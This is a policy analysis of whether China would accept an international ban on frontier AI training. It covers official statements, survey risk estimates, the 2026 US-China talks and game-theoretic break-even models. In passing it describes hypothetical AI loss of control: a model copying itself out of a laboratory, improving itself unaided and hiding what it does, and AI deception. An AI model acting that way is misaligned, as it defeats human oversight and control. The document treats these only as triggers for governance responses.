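| Statement | Extinction or human survival | Loss of control | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, 2023 | No | Yes | No, but wants a stop button |
| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | No | No | No, but criticises reckless competition |
| Safety framework, September 2025 | Survival | Yes | No |
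| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Zhong Yan, July 2026 | Only through others' warnings | Yes | Rejects refusing to develop AI |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Survival | Yes | No |
| Zeng Yi, 2023–2026 | Extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Yao, June 2025 | "Existential risks" | Warns of deception | No |
| Gao Wen | No | Yes, as grounds for narrow limits | Opposes it |

MIRI is hopeful about such statements, and argues in its memo that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, supports talks on an international institution under the United Nations and keeps asking for a common framework. But a government can want common rules without wanting the ban MIRI seeks, and none of the official statements in the memo endorses a ban.

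In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project challenged Western experts who thought that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. He cited the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security, and which officials use for accidents, hacking and threats to Party rule. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had pledged to test their models, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "surprising consensus" with developers abroad.

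Colville found that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the official chatbot standards, which emphasise "core socialist values". One set of sample questions for those standards treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and even academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's named some and gave similar praise.

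This is convincing evidence about the standards, but they govern what chatbots tell the public. A regulator can censor answers about Uyghurs and also worry that a future system will seize power. Colville wrote before Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article, which make it hard to treat "loss of control" as a phrase meant for foreign audiences. His argument is stronger as a point about priorities, because chatbots must pass the political tests before they can legally launch in China, whereas the companies' December pledge was voluntary.

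China and the United States could therefore agree to the same wording on "AI safety" for different reasons. The MIRI draft partly avoids this by setting limits in FLOP and chips, which mean the same in both languages. The negotiators would still need to agree on why the limits exist, because the treaty's technical body would have to revise them as the danger changes.

### Where the 10% comes from

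None of the official statements above quantifies the risk. According to Zhong, Geoffrey Hinton, the Canada-based computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told the 2025 conference in Shanghai that the probability of AI getting completely out of control (完全失控) was 10% to 20%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives the same range, but as Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

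The two versions would be equivalent only if complete loss of control always killed everyone:

chance of extinction through loss of control = chance of loss of control × chance that loss of control causes extinction

If the first chance were 15% and the second 50%, for example, multiplying them would give 7.5%. A Chinese official who read only Zhong's version would know the first number but have to guess the second.

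The 10% figure that Western writers often cite comes mainly from surveys by AI Impacts, an American research group. In 2022 it contacted researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and about one in six replied. In one question, it asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median of the 162 answers was 10%. The popular claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI comes from this result, but it usually omits disempowerment.

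A separate group of respondents answered a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. This is inconsistent with the higher median for the narrower question about loss of control, because the broader outcome includes the narrower one. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents overall, produced the same two medians.

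Some people inside the industry give higher figures or shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Rafizadeh's opinion column *AI*. The AI Impacts questions with the 5% and 10% medians set no deadline, so his estimate is more alarming than those medians even where the numbers are similar.

Chinese leaders don't have to accept any of these figures. The survey medians don't show what researchers working in China think, because they combine answers from many countries. The Chinese government may also discount an Anthropic employee's estimate because it suspects American companies' motives. Chinese leaders may have a secret estimate, or may never have asked for one.

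## China's response to the 2026 calls to slow down

In autumn 2026 Beijing had to respond publicly to a proposal to slow AI down. That was the closest thing yet to a test of whether China would accept a worldwide ban, but it was a poor test because the proposal came from the head of an American company who also wanted to keep China behind.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk also backed Amodei.

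Amodei didn't want a slowdown that let China take the lead. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that he wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers, because a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world. He asked for stronger controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The Insider reports that he also urged Washington to try to agree on international limits with Beijing.

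An example with invented figures shows why Amodei wanted both. Suppose American models lead Chinese ones by 8 points on some scale and both improve by 12 points a year. If only the United States halves its pace, China catches up in 16 months, which is the outcome Amodei feared. If both halve their pace, the lead stays at 8 points. If the United States slows to 6 points a year and curbs hold China to 3, the lead grows to 11 points after a year, which is the outcome Beijing thought he wanted.

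### The replies from Beijing

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. His criticism was about motives, and he didn't address whether slower development would be safer.

China Daily's editorial that day called the American executives' remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. It argued that curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, and that the Americans were therefore now turning to software. It also objected to a few American companies writing the rules among themselves, saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." According to The Insider, which drew on a Washington Post report, Global Times ran a column that compared the proposal to Cold War containment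 and called the American companies hypocritical and short-sighted.

The same report quotes an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the internet regulator's magazine. Chen wrote that some countries use national security as a cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology, and that AI has become a new arena of rivalry between major powers. The article is better evidence of what the security ministry already thought than of how it judged the calls to slow down, although The Insider presents it as part of the reaction to Amodei. It came out on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so Chen probably wrote it earlier, and the quoted passage is about export controls.

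Chinese experts made the argument at greater length in a Global Times article, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

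The experts were right that the proposal would help preserve the American lead, since Amodei said the curbs were meant to do that. The complaint about rule-making is weaker, because he also wanted talks with Beijing. Neither point shows that the danger he described isn't real. China's own safety framework, updated on the same day as the editorial, also warned about recursive self-improvement.

Some of the argument would apply to any American policy. House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium because the United States might lose its edge over China, and the Global Times experts saw containment in that position too. If slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, the accusation is little help in predicting which American offer China would accept.

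Beijing lost nothing by replying angrily. Washington had made no offer for it to accept or refuse, and President Trump rejected the slowdown on the same Monday. American companies could have slowed down without China's permission, and Washington could tighten its export controls whatever China said.

### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The two governments held their first formal AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue. Because it was held within the trade talks, economic officials were responsible for discussing AI safety, and either side could more easily link it to tariffs or chips.

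Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House's name therefore doesn't mean that the two governments have begun negotiating about AI more capable than humans.

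Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, by China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", apparently meaning the Chinese. Twelve days earlier, China Daily had accused the United States of wanting to stop China's progress.

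In April, US government testers estimated the American lead at eight months. Trump put it at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up". A verified ban would require him to open American data centres to Chinese inspectors, so he might refuse even if Xi agreed.

### What the two sides might discuss

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, made three suggestions for the November talks in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). The two countries could first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. The article cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the two sides had very little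 time in September, so they planned to take up specific issues in November.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) went further, proposing that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response, including when training should slow or halt. CICIR is a think tank affiliated with Chen Yixin's ministry.

In a hypothetical version of such a scheme, if a model from one country helped to hack a company, that country's government might only have to notify the other. If a model copied itself out of a laboratory, both countries might slow the training of similar models. If tests showed that a model could improve itself without human help and hide what it was doing, both might stop training them.

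Under Liu's scheme, training would continue until something triggered a halt, whereas the MIRI draft would stop frontier training at the start. China could accept Liu's version without giving up anything immediately, which makes it much easier to sign. The scheme would work only if the tests detected the danger in time and both governments believed the results. Although it is one think-tank scholar's idea and not an offer from China, it suggests that an expert close to the security establishment can publicly propose a conditional halt, which outsiders might have doubted after Beijing's reaction to Amodei.

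Bessent's plans were more modest. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules could delay the release of a dangerous system but wouldn't prevent a company from training it.

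### Shenzhen and after

On 16 November Washington announced its rule against Chinese companies renting advanced American chips abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips, CNA reports, despite the commerce ministry's threat of countermeasures.

In Shenzhen, Xi's and Trump's public statements about AI didn't match. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. He told NBC they had agreed that guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. When asked what that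 meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece.

More specifically, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control but no particular limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

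China's shorter version is the safer guide to what Beijing accepted, because Xi's government wrote it and may have to defend it later. Trump and Bessent might be describing a real conversation, but a shared dislike of machines making military decisions is close to what Xi and President Biden had already put in writing about nuclear weapons in 2024, and it does not concern slowing development.

The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN, a Taiwanese news site. By 1 December, neither government appears to have published a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, had told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom it could talk to.

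On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its rules on overseas computing and advanced chips to suppress Chinese AI, the Hong Kong site HK01 reports. Trump and Xi are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has its own plan for governing AI internationally. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese officials said its broad aims were to promote cooperation on innovation, help countries with little AI of their own, and coordinate rules and standards.

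As Li proposed it, the organisation would not cap training compute, stop anyone from building a more capable model or send inspectors into data centres. It might restrict companies indirectly if members adopted common safety tests and made them compulsory at home. Much of its work could continue under a ban, because countries could still share existing models and train people to use them.

The organisation would give China the influence over rules that China Daily said Amodei's plan denied it. It would also appeal to developing countries, which have more to gain from cheap access to AI than from a dispute about who leads in frontier AI. Beijing doesn't present the organisation as a replacement for the United Nations. Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that China would also keep talking with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to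 maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

The United States is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai while the US president opposes "globalist regulation", and the organisation could not run a ban without the United States. But its members could later endorse limits that the United States and China had agreed.

### What Beijing turned down

The table compares the autumn's proposals with the MIRI draft.

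| Proposal | Limit on training | Same terms for both countries | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's slowdown | Slower pace | No, tighter curbs on China | Outside evaluators in companies that agree |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | None | Yes | None announced |
| Yuyuan Tantian's agenda | None | Yes | Consequences for failing to report |
| Liu Chong's response levels | Slow or halt at an agreed level of risk | Yes | Unclear |
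| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | Yes | None proposed |
| MIRI draft | Fixed cap | Yes | Inspectors in data centres |

No one with the power to deliver a ban on equal terms, with inspections on both sides, offered China one. Some American politicians want such a ban. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party will control Congress from January, but she doesn't speak for the party, and Trump would still conduct any negotiations.

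China's refusal therefore reveals little about its reservation price, the worst terms it would accept. In simplified form:

China's net gain = value of lower risk − AI benefits forgone − cost of curbs aimed at China

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt would deprive China of benefits worth 4 units and that the American curbs would deprive it of another 5. If China valued the reduction in risk at 6, it would reject a halt with the curbs, which would leave it 3 units worse off, but accept one without them, which would leave it 2 units better off. If it valued the reduction at 1, it would reject both. Beijing's public reply to Amodei could have been the same in either case. This calculation leaves out the burden of inspections, which could be large enough to change China's decision.

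Better evidence would be a step that required Beijing to give up money or influence. Beijing could delay a leading Chinese model over safety concerns, offer to limit training if Washington lifted its chip controls, or let foreign inspectors into one data centre as a trial. China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a dialogue and an incident channel, or by accusing Amodei of self-interest. China's answer to a private American offer of equal limits would be more informative than either, because Chinese officials could respond without having to look tough in public.

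## Comparing the costs with the risk

China's losses from the ban would come at different times and affect different people. The entries in the table are judgements, and the last column shows how much confidence each one deserves.

| Stake | What frozen AI preserves | What China loses | How soon | Who bears it | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Spread of existing models | GDP 1% to 5% lower after ten years, more if AI would automate research | Slowly, mostly after 2030 | Nearly everyone | Fair for ten years, poor after that |
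| Ageing | Factory robots and single-purpose machines | General-purpose robots for care and housework | Late 2030s and 2040s | Frail old people and their families | Poor, since the robots may come late anyway |
| Chips | Inference data centres and the chips they need | Training clusters' main purpose, research on faster chips | At once | Internet companies, lenders, local governments | Fair for write-downs, poor for research |
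| Military | Small models, drones, routine analysis | Better planning aids and cyber tools | Little before the 2030s | The PLA, though American forces lose too | Poor, and the net effect could be a gain |
| Domestic control | Cameras, censorship and court software | Better prediction and interpretation | Slowly | The Party and police | Very poor, since nobody can measure it |

Four of these losses would start small and grow. Only the chip industry would be hit immediately, and not very hard. The largest losses are also the hardest to estimate, because they depend on what AI would have become by the 2040s.

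Adding up the five rows would count some losses twice, because growth forecasts already include much of the output from better robots and the revenue from training clusters. The size of the military loss depends on how much the United States gives up. Weaker surveillance would be a loss for the Party, but many Chinese people would consider it a benefit.

### A rule for deciding

China gains from the ban if:

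r × p × L > C + q × D

On the left, p is the risk of extinction without a ban, r is the share of that risk the ban removes, and L is what China would lose by extinction. On the right, C is the value of the benefits forgone, q is the chance that a rival cheats successfully, and D is the harm to China from that cheating. L covers only China's people, so the rule doesn't require Beijing to care about anyone else.

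Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even risk, at which signing and refusing are equally good:

break-even risk = (C + q × D) ÷ (r × L)

Suppose China's loss from extinction, L, is 100 and its loss if a rival cheats successfully is 30. With a 10% chance of successful cheating, the expected loss from cheating is 3. Suppose also that the ban removes 80% of the risk. If the forgone benefits are worth 10, the break-even risk is (10 + 3) ÷ 80, or about 16%. If they are worth 3, it is (3 + 3) ÷ 80, or 7.5%. The survey medians of 5% and 10% for extinction or disempowerment fall on either side of 7.5%.

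All these values are illustrative. C is the one that economists have done most to pin down.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his main model, AI raises growth in income per person from 2% to 10% a year, permanently, but first carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The society should use the AI if:

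(1 − chance of extinction) × well-being with AI > well-being without AI

The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of total well-being without AI to total well-being with it. Total well-being is the sum of everyone's well-being over all future years, with later years counting for less.

To compare income with survival, Jones uses what Americans are willing to pay for safety. That implies a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

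The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves what one more dollar is worth to them. When γ is 2, it cuts that worth to a quarter, and when γ is 3, to an eighth. The table shows this limit in each case.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite income at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
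|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is above 1, the benefit people can get from money has an upper limit. People who already live comfortably are fairly close to that limit, so even unlimited wealth adds little, while death takes away everything they have. Jones finds the top row unappealing because at a γ of 1, a society would accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite income. Much of economics uses a γ above 1.

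The last column supposes that AI also cures enough diseases to cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk then rises to more than a quarter, even when γ is 3. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra income does, because Jones measures both longer life and extinction in years of life.

Jones's society has no rivals, and it removes all the risk by not using the AI. In the rule above, r is therefore 1 and q is 0, so his acceptable risk is C as a percentage of L. With L at 100 and γ at 2, C is about 5 if growth is 10% a year, and 29 if longer lives are also counted.

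Most forecasts for China are far more modest. If the ban cut growth from 3.5% to 3% a year forever, Jones's formula would put C at about 0.5 when γ is 2 and about 3 when γ is close to 1. People with lower incomes gain more from extra money, so the Chinese figures should be somewhat higher than ones based on American values. Even if a year of life in China were worth only three years' consumption instead of six, though, C would be only about 1 when γ is 2. A C of 3 is therefore a high estimate for the loss of ordinary growth, and a C of 10 would require further losses, such as large medical gains forgone or serious military and political setbacks.

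Those medical gains matter more than anything else in C. If AI halved the death rate, the break-even risk would rise to 32 ÷ 80, or 40%, and China should refuse the ban under almost any common estimate of the danger. The prospect of fewer deaths should interest China's government because the country's population is ageing. However, the narrow medical AI that the MIRI draft permits would preserve part of the benefit, and Jones assumes the halved death rate rather than forecasting it.

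Jones also leaves out a reason for caution. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think the first is much worse because nobody would be left.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers typically value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

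Suppose China valued lives at half the American rate relative to income. Avoiding a 1% risk would then be worth about half a year's GDP. If the ban left GDP 3% lower after ten years, the losses over that decade would total about 16% of one year's GDP, so removing a risk of about a third of a percentage point would offset them. The losses would be larger in later decades, and the calculation assumes that nobody cheats.

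### Cheating and the risk that remains

When C is only 3, half the right-hand side comes from the chance of cheating. Raising q from 10% to 30% doubles the break-even risk to 15%, and perfect verification would cut it to under 4%. If a rival's success would be 80% as bad for China as extinction, the break-even risk is about 14%.

The share of risk removed, r, has at least as much influence because everything else in the formula is divided by it. If the ban removed only 40% of the danger, the break-even risk would be 15%, and if it removed 20%, the break-even risk would be 30%. The ban could remove that little if a country outside it built superintelligence, or if algorithms kept improving until a small, unmonitored cluster was enough to build it. C has the widest range, from under 1 to about 30, but a negotiator in Beijing can do little to change it. Better inspections would improve both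 q and r.

The chance of successful cheating may also grow over time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up, and the less time the other has to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it cheated two years later.

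Shorter warning times require closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. The agreement would last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if it cost twice as much. The numbers are invented, and he assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The MIRI draft's optional cap on chip production would greatly slow this process, and without the cap a halt of several decades looks hard to sustain.

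### A ban that ends

If the ban ended and development resumed, China would receive many of the benefits late instead of never. Economists discount delayed benefits. At 3% a year, a 20-year delay reduces a benefit's value by 45%, and a five-year delay reduces it by 14%. If the loss under a permanent ban were 10, it would therefore be 4.5 under a 20-year ban and 1.4 under a five-year ban. With r still at 0.8, the break-even risk would fall from 16% to about 9% for the 20-year ban and about 5.5% for the five-year ban.

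But a shorter ban probably removes less of the risk. If five years of safety research eliminated only 30% of it, the break-even risk would be about 15%, only slightly lower than for a permanent ban.

In the worst case, the world resumes AI development after 20 years knowing no more about safety than before. The ban would then postpone both extinction and the benefits of AI by 20 years. With the same discounting, postponing extinction is worth 45% of L, and the break-even risk is about 17%. China would forgo less under a temporary ban than under a permanent one, but the trade-off improves only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

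*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a case in which an AI company first puts all its chips into safety research, then carries out its original development plan later than scheduled. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for the plan instead of half, leaving more for safety research. In this case, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

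In the rule's terms, that delay has an r of nearly 0.9 at a modest cost. But the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research is much less productive than he assumes, a short delay would achieve little.

### When stopping is stable

The rule covers only two choices for China, accepting the whole ban or refusing it. But China might do even better if the United States stopped and China secretly continued. Many people therefore call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

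*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this is true only when the risk is low. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 1 to a country, losing it −1, extinction −9 and a halt by both 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows China's average result when the winner's AI has a 5% or a 20% chance of killing everyone. The American results are the same with the countries' roles swapped.

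| | The United States stops | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China stops** | 0 at either risk | −1.4 at 5% risk, −2.6 at 20% |
| **China races** | +0.5 at 5% risk, −1 at 20% | −0.45 at 5% risk, −1.8 at 20% |

At 5% risk, China does better by racing in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% risk, China prefers to stop if the United States stops, because even an uncontested race is more likely to hurt China than help it. The game is then a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable but so is mutual racing, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

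The switch comes at this level of risk:

crossover risk = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm from extinction)

With the values above, the crossover is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If extinction were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%. The crossover doesn't depend on how much a country fears losing, because a country that races while its rival has stopped can't lose.

A treaty is worth having whether the risk is above or below the crossover. At 5% risk, both countries still prefer a joint halt to a joint race, but each would gain by cheating, so the treaty needs inspectors and penalties. At 20% risk, neither wants to cheat if it trusts the other. On these values, China should stop at 20% risk if it puts the chance of a secret American race below about 56%. At 12% risk, it should stop only if it puts that chance below about 19%.

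The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that countries tend to race when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about restraint in *The Manhattan Trap*. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, a race is so dangerous that governments which put survival first face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma.

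China is behind, though, which may make restraint less attractive to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who can each race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both behaved alike, and the winner takes everything. By the paper's formula, the laggard should join a mutual pause only if catastrophe is at least 3.1 times as bad as winning is good, while the leader should join if catastrophe is bad at all. If the other side keeps racing, the thresholds rise to about 15 times for the laggard and 3 times for the leader.

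In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is harder to persuade partly because a pause is a slower, perfectly safe race that the leader will probably win. The MIRI draft would stop both sides for decades, and nobody would win in the meantime. China's threshold for joining it should therefore be lower than their figures suggest, unless Beijing expects the Americans to be first again when the ban ends.

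Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater danger may not slow a race once it is under way. If China believes that the United States will deploy dangerous AI whatever happens, it will see extinction as about equally likely whether or not it stops. Its decision then depends only on who would win. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, where r would be close to zero. It is much weaker against a verified treaty, because the treaty would stop the American programme too.

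The value of winning the race is uncertain as well. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) doubts that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that so far only Washington seems to be promoting a race to superintelligence. If Beijing isn't trying to win one, it has less to gain by cheating, so restraint can be stable even if the risk is lower.

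Some Chinese companies do have that ambition. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's decision to race is poor evidence of what is good for China, or even for the company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

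### What China's leaders might weigh differently

The rule assumes that Beijing wants what is best for the Chinese population. Roussel and colleagues make a similar assumption about every country. They admit that it is a simplification, because a ruling party also wants to stay in power, and give American elections as an example. The Communist Party doesn't face competitive elections, but it fears losing power at least as much as American parties do.

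Suppose Party leaders count losing power as a harm of 60, on the scale where extinction is 100. If slower growth under the ban made them 5 percentage points more likely to lose power, that would add 3 to the costs and raise the break-even risk from 7.5% to about 11%. Leaders who thought the United States could overthrow them if it cheated would also put D well above 30.

Party survival can also favour the ban. If continued AI development would make losing power 10 percentage points more likely, through mass unemployment or AI systems that officials couldn't control, preventing that increase would be worth 6 to the Party. This cancels C + q × D, so the leaders should sign even if they saw no risk of extinction. Whether Party survival counts for or against the ban therefore depends on whether the leaders think advanced AI would obey them, and so far they have behaved as if it would.

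An individual leader's interests may also differ. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that, for someone in power, building superintelligence soon could determine whether they die of old age or live almost indefinitely. Jones's results suggest how strong that motive could be. Xi is in his seventies, so he would lose far more from a 20-year delay than a student would.

Leaders may also discount a risk that nobody has experienced. A government that accepted an estimate of 10% but gave it only a fifth of its proper weight would act as if the risk were 2%, which in effect raises the break-even risk from 7.5% to 37.5%. China's long Covid lockdowns show that it will accept large losses to prevent deaths, but Covid was already killing people when the lockdowns began. Scher and colleagues note that governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents hundreds of times less likely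 than a 10% risk of extinction, but past accidents strongly influenced those rules too.

A leader who cares only about the next ten years would ignore most of the ban's losses, since the biggest ones come later, but would still have to deal with the write-downs, the angry companies and the foreign inspectors. Such a leader might sign if they expected superintelligence by 2030, but would have almost no reason to if they expected it in 2050.

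Beijing may also doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, which would lower its estimate of the risk. It would also lower some of the costs, because a rival that broke the ban couldn't build superintelligence if it is impossible. Suppose superintelligence, if it can be built, carries a 20% risk of extinction, and C is 3 from ordinary growth alone. With the other values unchanged, China should sign if it puts the chance that superintelligence is possible above 23%. If superintelligence would also bring benefits worth another 7, the threshold is 50%.

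Uncertainty can make racing less attractive too. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty in their model, the laggard's threshold for joining a mutual pause falls from 3.1 to about 1.8, because cutting corners improves its chances less. A Chinese government unsure about superintelligence might therefore see little to gain from cheating on a ban, even if it saw little reason to propose one.
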